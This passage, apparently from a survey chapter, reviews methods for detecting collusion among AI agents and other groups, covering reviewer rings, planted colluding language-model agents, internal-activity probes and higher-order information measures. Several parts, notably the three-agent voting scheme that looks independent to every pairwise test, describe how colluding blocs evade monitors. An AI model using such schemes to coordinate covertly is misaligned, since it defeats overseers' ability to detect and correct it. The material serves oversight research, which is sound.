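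A bloc that acts together rarely enough may escape every such test. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) uses the theory of hidden messages to argue that an outside observer can do no better than chance at detecting hidden coordination below some rate. However, the paper's results are placeholders rather than measurements.

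## Tests on legislators, reviewers and AI agents

Researchers have tried correlation clustering and related methods on parliaments, conference reviewers and software agents. In some of these tests nobody knew the true groups, so researchers could check whether a partition fit the recorded agreements and disagreements and matched other facts about the members, but they couldn't count its mistakes. In other tests researchers planted the colluders, which let them count mistakes but meant they had to decide how the colluders would behave.

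### Coalitions in two parliaments

Aref and Neal used their two linear programs to partition 19 signed networks of the US House of Representatives, one for each two-year session from 1981 to 2018. Each network had about 445 legislators, with signs based on the bills they had sponsored together.

Everyone knew the legislators' parties, but nobody had a list of their true coalitions, so Aref and Neal compared partitions by their frustrated edges. In every session, dividing the House by party frustrated more edges than the best division into two groups, which in turn frustrated more than the best division into three. These are the proven minimums for four of the sessions:

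| Session began | Edges | Two groups | Three groups | Any number of groups | Smallest optimal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 4,954 | 280 | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| 1995 | 13,019 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2005 | 21,601 | 69 | 44 | 34 | 7 |
| 2017 | 31,936 | 221 | 38 | 35 | 4 |

The smallest optimal number of groups ranged from three to seven, and was three only in the session that began in 1995. Aref and Neal still studied the division into three groups because adding more improved the fit only slightly. The best divisions into three groups left between 0.05% and 2.5% of edges frustrated.

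The three groups were a large liberal coalition, a large conservative one and a smaller third one, which had between 4 members (in 2013) and 69 (in 2009). The third coalition's politics shifted from very liberal in the 1980s to centre-right around 2000, and it was usually on the same side as the majority party. Its members were also unusually good at getting bills passed. On a scale where the average legislator scores 1, the third coalition had the highest average of the three in 14 of the 19 sessions. In the session that began in 2003, its 46 members averaged 2.38, compared with 1.27 for the conservative coalition and 0.43 for the liberal one.

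This is encouraging for an overseer, because the method found a group that party labels did not show, and the group differed from the rest in something the signs did not directly measure. But the two measures overlap a little, because the effectiveness score counts the bills a legislator sponsored as well as how far they got, and the networks are also based on sponsorship.

The third coalition may not have been much of an alliance. Its members had 21 negative edges for every positive one, while members of the two large coalitions had fewer than three. About a quarter of the third coalition's negative edges were with members of the same party, compared with 8% for everyone else. Two legislators with no edge between them can share a group without penalty, so people who clashed with both large coalitions could be grouped together even if they had few edges with one another. Limiting the number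 of groups to three makes this more likely because it forces smaller groups to merge.

Individual memberships are also uncertain, because Aref and Neal are sure that their networks have several optimal partitions but could not list them all. Some members, such as Barney Frank in the late 1980s and Christopher Smith around 2000, recurred from session to session, which is better evidence of membership than a single partition.

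Legislators sponsor bills in public, and the third coalition was hidden only because people usually sort the House by party. The study supports the claim that exact partitioning can find structure in a real record, but it did not test whether the method can tell collusion from shared interests.

Work on the European Parliament has the same limit. *Signed Graph Analysis for the Interpretation of Voting Behavior* turned the votes of 2009–14 into 4,150 signed networks by separating countries, political groups, policy areas and years. The researchers removed edges with weights close to zero, which they regarded as noise. This discarded 43% of the edges on average but only 26% of the total weight. On the slowest networks, it cut running time by almost 90% for a fast approximate method but by only 5% to 10% for the exact method. Earlier work on the same parliament by members of the team found that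 using the negative edges gave significantly different partitions from ordinary community detection, so an overseer who recorded only agreements might find different groups.

### Collusion rings among reviewers

Computer science conferences often ask authors to review one another's papers. Reviewers first bid for the papers they want to review, and some have formed collusion rings, whose members bid for one another's papers to approve them. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could find such rings from bids and authorship alone.

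They added colluders to two datasets that they assumed were otherwise honest, so they knew who the true colluders were. One dataset held real bids from a 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with 596 reviewers and 526 papers. The other held artificial bids modeled on those of a large machine-learning conference, with 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers. For each ring, they picked authors at random and added bids among them until the ring reached a chosen density. In the simpler of their two versions, density was the share of ordered pairs in which the first member had bid on at least one of the second's papers. They ran 50 trials for each combination of ring size and density.

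Even the most blatant small rings were hard to find. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no detector's output overlapped with the ring by more than 31% on average. The overlap is the number of reviewers in both sets divided by the number in either, so a detector that flags ten reviewers, five of them in the ring, scores 33%. Larger rings were easier to find. On the conference data, TellTail, the best detector for the simpler version, reliably found dense rings of moderate to large size. But no detector found rings of up to 20 members when their density was 80% or less.

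The undetected rings still did well. Jecmen and colleagues calculated which papers each reviewer would receive and reported how much colluders could gain without being caught:

| | Conference bids | Artificial bids |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders' papers that went to a fellow colluder | 30% | 24% |
| Colluders with at least one such paper | 54% | 35% |

The first of two reasons for the poor detection is that honest reviewers with similar interests also bid on one another's papers. In the artificial data, some honest groups of four bid on every paper they could within the group. No detector can distinguish a ring from an honest group of the same size and density using only the bids within each group.

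The second is that the detectors looked for the wrong thing. On the conference data, no honest group of 8 to 12 reviewers was fully connected, but the detectors still missed fully connected rings of that size. One of them, optimal quasi-clique discovery, scores a group by

links inside the group − one third of the possible links.

A ring of ten with all 90 possible links scores 90 − 30 = 60. A loose group of 30 honest reviewers with 42% of its 870 possible links scores about 75, so the detector would rank the honest group above the ring.

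When Jecmen and colleagues made one version of the detector search more thoroughly, by giving it ten extra random starting points, it often found groups with higher scores but less overlap with the true ring. This matters for exact methods, because proving that a partition has the best possible score does not help detect collusion if the score does not measure it.

These graphs had no negative edges, and the detectors returned one suspicious group rather than a partition, so the percentages do not carry over to correlation clustering. But the detectors' score is closely related to the correlation clustering objective. If the fraction in the formula were one half and every missing link counted as a negative edge, the score would be half the surplus of positive over negative edges inside the group. Correlation clustering maximises the total of this surplus over all groups. It could therefore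 return the ring and the larger honest group as separate groups, but the overseer would still have to work out which one was the ring.

An overseer of a committee of agents may also have better data than a conference does, because agents vote many times while reviewers bid once. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that bids and authorship are not enough for the detectors they tried, though they have not proved that every detector would fail. They suggest adding data on the strength of each bid, past co-authorship and how closely each paper matches a reviewer's own work. They also advise a manual investigation before any action against a suspected ring, since a false accusation could ruin a career.

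### Simulated agents that rate one another

Some online communities let members rate one another, and colluders can exploit this by exchanging high ratings. EigenTrust is an algorithm that calculates each member's reputation from these ratings, giving more weight to raters who have good reputations themselves. If t_ij is the trust that agent j places in agent i, the reputation of agent i is

r_i = the sum over all agents j of t_ij × r_j.

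Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, found that EigenTrust accuses many honest agents when there are several colluding groups, because it confuses colluders with honest agents that are merely bad at their work. Both have low reputations. Their remedy was to cluster the agents first, in four steps:

1. Give each pair a similarity that is high when both agents rate each other highly and about equally.
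2. Divide the agents into a chosen number of groups using spectral clustering.
3. Calculate the average reputation of each group and remove any group at or below a threshold.
4. Recalculate the reputations and repeat until every remaining group is above the threshold.

They illustrate this with eight agents, among which 3 and 4 are colluding, as are 5 and 6. The threshold is 0.11.

| Group | Average reputation, first round | Second round |
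|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (honest) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 (colluding) | 0.12 | 0.10, removed |
| 5 and 6 (colluding) | 0.06, removed | |
| 7 and 8 (honest) | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Agents 3 and 4 were above the reputation threshold in the first round because agents 5 and 6 had rated them highly. After 5 and 6 were removed, the reputations of 3 and 4 fell below the threshold.

Clustering alone could not have identified the colluders. Agents 1 and 2, who were not colluding, gave each other the same 0.9 ratings and had the same similarity score as the colluding pairs. Only the ratings from agents outside the pair distinguished them from colluders. The result was also sensitive to the threshold. At 0.13, the method would have removed the honest agents 7 and 8 in the first round, and at 0.09 it would not have removed agents 3 and 4.

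In simulations with 10,000 agents, 2,500 of them colluding, 97% of the agents that the new method accused were colluders, compared with 77% for the team's earlier version of EigenTrust. If both methods had caught every colluder, the new one would have accused about 77 honest agents and the earlier one about 747. The new method's advantage was larger when colluders were rarer.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Cotronei and colleagues defined colluders as agents that rate one another highly and receive low ratings from everyone else, but honest agents may also rate undetected colluders highly. Cotronei and colleagues also set the threshold by hand and tested several values for the number of groups, keeping the one that gave the best results. An overseer who does not know who is colluding cannot tell which value is best.

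### A wiki full of agents

In 2026, AI agents used a German wiki as a message board, leaving rare data from outside the laboratory. Over about six weeks they posted roughly 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, mostly to pass on answers to timed research questions. Volunteers later found more sites where AI agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

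The posts showed that agents were helping one another, but nobody had a complete list of who worked with whom. Murtuza tried to measure the coordination from the wiki's logs. The test counted how many pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents, then compared this with the count after shuffling the agents' names. If agents were responding to one another, the real count should be higher.

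The first attempt gave a p-value of 0.0005, but this was not valid evidence of coordination because the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before the test began. Murtuza found the error by noticing that all 2,286,667 pairs were from different agents. The real count was therefore the highest possible, and shuffling could only lower it. Almost any log would have given the same p-value, which is the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

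Discarding pairs of edits by the same author before shuffling the names can make a page falsely appear to support coordination. Suppose agent X edits a page twice and agent Y then edits it twice, all on one day. Four of the six pairs of edits have different authors. Any shuffle of the names among the edits gives the same count, so the page is no evidence for or against coordination. But if the program first discards the two same-author pairs, all four remaining pairs have different authors in the real data, while only two of them do in two-thirds of the shuffles.

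An overseer could easily do the same thing by picking out the applications on which A, B and C agreed, and then testing whether they agreed unusually often there. The overseer has to choose the applications before anyone looks at who agreed.

For the corrected test, Murtuza kept every pair, including those in which one agent made both edits. The main version left out eight general pages, including the front page, and agents with fewer than five edits. Of the remaining 27,162 pairs, 88.6% came from different agents, which was significantly lower than the shuffled counts. Agents followed their own edits more often than expected by chance, probably because many of them built up long pages in a single session. The direction of the result was the same whether Murtuza required at least one, three, five or ten edits per agent.

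The agents may still have worked together. In the full data, 4,320 of 13,692 edits (32%) contained the kind of language that agents used to pass on information. The test was bad at detecting coordination. If the 606 agents in the main version had each made the same number of edits, two random edits would have had different authors 99.8% of the time. Coordination could hardly have raised that figure, and an agent saving its work twice would have lowered it.

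Putting the eight excluded pages back increased the number of pairs to 556,513 and the share from different agents to 95%. The front page alone had 2,327 edits by 342 agents. Like an application that everyone approves, a page that everyone visits links agents that may have nothing else in common. Murtuza removed these pages only from the tests they would distort, because agents and a volunteer moderator also fought over the wiki's content on the front page.

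### AI agents with planted colluders

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest laboratory test so far. Five language-model agents discussed mathematics, general knowledge or programming questions for up to three rounds. The researchers knew which agents were colluding because they had instructed two of them to push a wrong answer together.

The system labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning it or giving information. It then runs community detection on the supporting messages to find sets of agents that support one another, and scores each set on how much support its members give one another and how much they question outsiders. This resembles k-balance, except that k-balance finds the sets by minimising frustrated edges.

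When colluders tried to create a false consensus, this graph analysis alone was 63.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 83.2% when the system also asked the suspects test questions, so much of the success came from evidence outside the graph. The full system caught 86% to 91% of all colluders in these attacks. Depending on the subject, 78% to 83% of the agents it accused were colluders, so about one accusation in five was false. That share would probably be higher if colluders made up less than two-fifths of the agents.

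The colluders were also easy to detect with this kind of analysis, because Tao and colleagues had told them to endorse one another and question anyone who disagreed, which is the pattern that raises the score. The researchers acknowledge that real colluders might imitate ordinary discussion instead.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used signed edges to find individual saboteurs. A language model marks each message +1 if the recipient accepted it, −1 if the recipient contradicted it and 0 if it made little difference. The method works backwards from the final answer to give every agent an influence score between −1 and +1, then flags agents whose scores differ from the other agents' by an average of at least 1.5. It identified malicious agents with more than 90% accuracy.

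Because this method looks for outliers, a large bloc of colluders could cause it to flag honest agents instead. Suppose that in a group of five, the colluders all score +1 and the honest agents all score −1. With two colluders, each differs from the other agents by 1.5 on average, and the method flags both. With three, each colluder differs by only 1 on average and each honest agent by 1.5, so the method flags the two honest agents. Partitioning the agents would at least separate the two sides without labeling the smaller one as colluders.

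A third approach compares the models' internal activity. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a detector that looks for concepts present in the activity of two agents at once. In one set of tests with four agents, two of which were colluding, 99% of its correct alarms split the agents into the colluding pair and the other pair, compared with 33% by chance. But the detector could not identify which pair was colluding. A signed graph has the same ambiguity when two groups fit its signs perfectly.

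No published study appears to have tested exact correlation clustering on AI agents with a known colluding bloc. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* uses signed graphs that connect responses rather than agents with a lasting record. Del Giudice and colleagues planted no colluders in their groups.

Existing experiments would be hard to reuse for this purpose. Each of Mohsin and Rahman's committees, for example, votes only once, and the agreements from a single vote always fit two groups. A direct test would need the same agents to make many decisions together, with a bloc in some committees and only honest agents, built from the same models, in others.

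## Other evidence that a group is colluding

Suppose the overseer has ruled out chance, shared training and labels, and A, B and C still vote together too often. They may be colluding, or they may agree for an honest reason the overseer has not thought of. More votes of the same kind will not show which is true. Other kinds of evidence might, but each requires different access and has its own innocent explanations.

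| Evidence | What the overseer needs | What it can name | What it can mistake for collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement signs | A record of many votes | A group | Shared training, similar tastes |
| Public statements | The conversation | Agents that argue for an option | An honest preference |
| One agent's internal activity | Access to the model's internals | An individual agent | An instruction to collude that the agent refused |
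| Internal activity that agents share | The internals of every agent | A pair, or a split into two sides | Reading the same material, having the same job |
| Harm to the common goal | A measure of good outcomes and a suspected group | The cost of that group | Mistakes, luck, greater skill |
| Votes of three or more agents taken together | A record of votes and a fact to test them against | A set of agents | A shared influence, ordinary teamwork |

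### Before and after the vote

Mohsin and Rahman compared 1,000 attempts at collusion with 1,900 innocent committees, all made up of copies of one model. In each attempt, some agents received a private instruction to steer the committee towards one option, the target, without anyone noticing, although the evidence in the case supported the other option. The innocent committees included 300 in which agents refused the instruction and 600 in which agents coordinated privately but honestly.

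One of their tests was a simple rule that flags a committee if anyone votes for the target. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of collusion looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The rule scored 0.990 after the vote, but it caught no attempts before the vote because there were no votes to check.

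The score after the vote overstates how well the rule detects collusion. It covers only successful collusion, which Mohsin and Rahman defined as every colluder voting for the target, so the pattern the rule checks for was present by definition. Applying the rule also requires knowing which option is the target, and the foundation's overseer does not know which applications a bloc wants to fund. In a second task, where agents reviewed changes to software, honest boards sometimes approved the flawed change too, and the rule caught only 15% of collusion when set to flag 1% of honest boards.

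An agreement graph built from votes has the same timing problem, because the committee has already decided by the time the votes are available, and the graph needs votes from many decisions. The foundation could limit the damage by delaying payments until someone has checked the votes.

A graph built from public statements would be available earlier, but it would miss most attempts. In the 57% of attempts where no colluder argued for the target before the vote, the public positions contain no sign of the bloc. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a classifier on every member's position in every round, and it caught 5% of all attempts with false alarms limited to 1%. A signed graph of the same positions would contain less information than the classifier used, so it probably wouldn't do better.

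Silent attempts also succeeded less often, about 14% of the time, compared with about 78% for attempts in which a colluder spoke up. Only 19% of the 412 successful attempts were silent. An overseer who reads the conversation is therefore more likely to see a colluder argue for the target when the collusion works. But the classifier still missed most of the attempts in which colluders spoke, because honest agents argued for the target too.

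A search can miss even open coordination if it uses the wrong words. On the German wiki, Murtuza first searched for ordinary terms such as "message" and "reply" and found 33 edits. Murtuza found all 4,320 only after reading a sample of the posts and adding the agents' own terms, such as "relay" and "cohort", to the search.

### Instructions and decisions inside the model

An overseer with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. A probe can run before the vote, and it scores each agent separately, so it can flag individual agents. However, it is unclear what the score measures.

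In earlier tests of probes, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman checked for this using agents that were instructed to collude but refused. The probe recipe published by Rose and colleagues scored 0.46 at telling colluders from these refusers, no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published method, AcMAS, from its description. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of ordinary agents.

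They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its innocent examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of attempts with false alarms limited to 1%. To find out what the probe relied on, they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again. The probe's score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Part of that drop may come from giving the probe unfamiliar input, but the probe also flagged 59% of committees in which the colluders had received the instruction and never acted on it.

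A record of votes can clear an agent that refused to collude. All the instructed agents voted for the target in 41% of the collusion attempts, but in only 4% of the committees with refusers. Votes are less useful for telling colluding agents from agents that merely agree, and a probe can help there. If A, B and C vote together and a probe also finds signs of an instruction to collude in all three, the case for collusion is much stronger than with either result alone.

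A probe for the decision to collude would be better still. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction to collude but told them that going along was their choice. They then trained a probe to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. Both groups had received the instruction, so the probe could not rely on it. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one committee in a hundred contained a bloc, about two in three alarms would be false. The probe's worst mistakes were flagging honest coordinators, because it responded to private agreement in general.

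Agents may also collude because of their training, in which case there is no instruction to detect. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents, the decision probe gave those agents higher scores than honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.93. But at the threshold set on instructed agents, it flagged only 14% of the committees that contained the trained colluders. The stronger probe flagged all of those committees, but also 21% to 28% of the innocent ones.

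### Information that agents share

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for groups by comparing agents' internal states, whereas a probe examines one agent at a time. For each pair of agents, they estimate the mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. This gives a graph with a nonnegative weight on every pair.

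They then divide the agents into two sides, P and Q, looking for a low value of

cut / volume(P) + cut / volume(Q).

The cut is the total weight between agents on opposite sides. The volume of a side is the sum, over its members, of their weights to all other agents. The method divides the cut by each side's volume and adds the two results, which discourages it from splitting off a single weakly connected agent. Suppose A and B share 0.9 bits, C and D share 0.9 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1 bits. Separating A and B from C and D gives a score of 0.36, while separating A and C from B and D gives 1.82, so the method prefers the first split. For larger groups, the method uses a fast spectral approximation, which assigns each agent a number and separates the agents with positive numbers from those with negative ones.

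Unlike correlation clustering, this method always returns two sides, even if there are no groups. Berg and colleagues therefore also divide the average weight within the sides by the average weight between them. A ratio near 1 means the split should be ignored. In the example with four agents, the ratio is 9.

Their most relevant test used agents that behaved alike without any contact. They separately trained twelve small networks, in three sets of four, and taught every member of a set to copy the same fixed rule. Members of a set gave the same answer 98.4% of the time. Clustering the networks by behaviour recovered the three sets perfectly, and an overseer might have mistaken these sets for colluding blocs. The mutual-information graph gave a ratio of 1.01 and correctly showed no groups.

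This result depended on giving each network different random inputs during the measurement. When all the networks received the same inputs, the three sets reappeared. Networks with unrelated inputs and no contact had to have almost independent internal states, whatever they had learned. For the same reason, the measurement would miss two agents that had agreed in advance to back one university if the overseer showed them unrelated applications. The members of a real committee read the same applications, which brings the false groups back.

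The method found groups in networks that Berg and colleagues had rewarded for acting together. But the members of each group also received a common target as part of their input, which alone could have produced the shared information. Berg and colleagues recommend the method for deciding which agents to examine more closely, not for detecting collusion.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* handles shared material differently, by subtracting what a pair has in common with the rest of the committee. The J-space represents a model's internal activity as a weighted set of words that the model is inclined to say, whether or not it says them. For each word, the method scores a pair of agents by

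how strongly the two share it − how strongly they share it with the others, on average,

and counts negative scores as 0. A word that the application puts into every agent's activity cancels out.

This subtraction is why the method could not tell the colluding pair from the other pair in committees of four. Suppose the colluding agents A and B both hold the word "mislead", the honest agents C and D both hold "fair", and no other two agents share a word. Both pairs score 1. A fifth agent, E, that also held "fair" would break the tie by lowering C and D's score to 0.67, while A and B would still score 1. But if E held "mislead" instead, C and D would have the higher score, and the method would single out the honest pair because it looks for whatever is unusual in that committee.

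The words may help identify which side is colluding, which a signed graph with two unlabelled sides can't do. In tests with one large model, 86 of 100 colluders held words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse just before they replied, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. The colluding pair shared such a word that neither honest agent held in 35 of 50 colluding runs. In the 50 innocent runs, only 4 had a pair that shared such a word when the other agents did not hold it. None of these tests included agents that refused to collude, so the words may reflect the instruction to collude more than the decision to do so.

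The method also needs agents that run the same model and do the same job. With such agents, its AUROC averaged 0.78 after one round of discussion and 0.92 after three. In scenarios with different jobs, such as a developer and three reviewers, the average was 0.52, because honest agents with related jobs also share ideas. Copies of one model are also the most likely to share errors, so the method applies where agreement signs are hardest to interpret.

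### What a group costs

Internal activity may reveal a plan, but an overseer also needs to know whether the plan did any harm. In their COLOSSEUM framework, Nakamura and colleagues measure harm as regret, the amount by which the result falls short of what the system could have achieved:

regret = F(x*) − F(x).

F is the value of a set of decisions to the people running the system. The decisions in x combine what the suspected coalition did with what the other agents would normally do. x* is the best possible set of decisions or, when nobody knows the best set, it can instead be what the same agents do when not colluding. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition Δ-collusive if its regret is at least Δ.

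They also measure whether the coalition does better than the other agents. An agent's own regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If A and B each have a regret of 1 and the other four agents have regrets of 3, 4, 4 and 5, the advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. That could mean that A and B rigged the work in their favour, or that they are better at choosing tasks.

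To separate these explanations, Nakamura and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The agents were not told to collude. Across 19 models, the channel raised the average suspicion score that a language model gave their conversations by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel did not clearly change what the agents did. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain over 50 pairs of runs, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked it because its earlier gain was large, and they treat the result as exploratory.

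Collusion can also occur without raising regret. In a simulated hospital system, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to increase their own reward while leaving the total unchanged. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, total regret stayed about as low as with no coalition, and the members usually gained an advantage. A bloc on the foundation's committee could do something similar by choosing its favourite university whenever two applications were equally good. The foundation would not have approved this, but it would lose nothing that F measures.

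These measures start from a known coalition, which is their most important limitation for an overseer. Correlation clustering could supply a suspected one. The overseer should find the group using one set of decisions and calculate its regret on another, so that the same lucky or unlucky votes do not count twice. The foundation would also need some measure of F, such as how well the funded projects turned out, which could take years to learn.

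### Coordination that no pair reveals

All the graphs so far compare two agents at a time. Three agents can coordinate perfectly while every pair looks independent. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the standard example, in which two values are coin tosses and the third is 1 exactly when they differ. If 1 means yes, A, B and C would vote in one of four ways, each equally likely:

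| A | B | C | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Y | N | 2 |
| Y | N | Y | 2 |
| N | Y | Y | 2 |
| N | N | N | 0 |

Agents A, B and C each vote yes half of the time, and each pair agrees half of the time. Knowing one agent's vote doesn't help predict another's, but any two votes determine the third.

A bloc could use this to influence grants. Suppose the committee has seven members, a grant needs four yes votes, and the four honest members are split evenly. The application then passes if at least two of A, B and C vote yes. If those three voted by independent coin tosses, it would pass half the time, but the bloc passes it three times in four. For applications from rival universities, the bloc can use the four opposite patterns, which have one or three yes votes, so that only one in four passes.

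| | Favoured university | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each member of the bloc votes yes | 50% | 50% |
| Each pair in the bloc agrees | 50% | 50% |
| The application passes | 75% | 25% |

No agent's record shows any favouritism, and no pair agrees more or less often than chance predicts, so comparing pairs over a longer record would not help. Hiding this way halves the bloc's influence on these close decisions, because by voting openly as a bloc it could pass every favoured application and block every rival. Its members also need a way to coordinate on each application, such as a list of random votes agreed in advance.

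To find such a bloc, the overseer has to examine three votes together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses the measure

G₃ = I₃ − the largest I₂.

I₃ is the information that three agents together give about some outcome, and I₂ is the information that two of them give. A positive G₃ means that no pair reveals everything that the three reveal together. Suppose the outcome is whether an application came from the favoured university or a rival, and half of the applications came from each. Any two votes in the example then give 0 bits and all three give 1 bit, so G₃ is 1.

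The overseer needs to predict an outcome from outside the vote, because the voting rule makes honest votes informative in combination. If the overseer tried to predict whether the application passed, three honest coin-tossers would have a G₃ of 0.5, since two of their votes settle the result only when they match. The bloc would have a G₃ of 0 on favoured applications, because any two of its votes always determine the third. Choosing an outside outcome requires some idea of what the bloc wants, or a search through many possibilities with a correction for the number of tests.

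Another measure, the O-information, does not need a chosen outcome. It is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation:

- Total correlation is the sum of the agents' separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty.
- Dual total correlation is their joint uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains about each agent when all the others are known.

*Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) interprets a positive value as mostly repeated information and a negative value as mostly information that appears only in combination. Three agents that all vote according to the same coin toss score 2 − 1 = +1. The bloc scores 1 − 2 = −1 on favoured applications and the same on rivals when the two groups are scored separately. If the overseer pools equal numbers from each group, all eight voting patterns become equally common and the score is 0, the same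 as for independent agents.

A score near 0 can also hide real dependence, because the O-information measures only the difference between two kinds of information, which can cancel out. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) notes that a change in the score may come from either kind. Pairs of agents can also be informative when the score is negative. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) shows that if three agents' numerical ratings follow a joint normal distribution, the score is negative whenever the product of their three correlations is negative. In a signed graph, this case would be a triangle with one or three negative edges.

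Testing sets of three is practical for a small committee. Seven agents form 35 such sets, and each could follow either of the two voting patterns, so there are 70 tests. If honest votes on the favoured applications were coin tosses, eleven applications would be enough to establish the pattern at the 5% level after correcting for all 70 tests. A bloc that sometimes broke its own rule would take longer to detect. But a bloc of four can arrange its votes so that any three members also look independent, so larger sets need testing too, and twenty agents form more than a million sets of three or more.

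Riedl's experiments give little sign that language models coordinate in this way without being asked. In each group, ten agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions and used G₃ to predict the group's next error. G₃ was about 0 under two sets and slightly positive under the third, probably because those groups kept swinging between high and low totals. When agents were told to think about what the others might do, three agents together predicted the group's error, but the best pair predicted it about as well. These agents were also following Riedl's instructions, so even a high G₃ would have indicated teamwork rather than collusion.

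Dependence among three agents has the same innocent explanations as agreement between two. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* warns that a shared environment can produce this dependence without any interaction, and recommends interventions that remove the suspected shared influence. The overseer could close any private channels and give A, B and C fresh memories that contain no arrangement between them. If their joint pattern disappears, shared training did not cause it, because the models have not changed. If the pattern continues, the cause may be their training, something all three still read, or a channel the overseer has not found.
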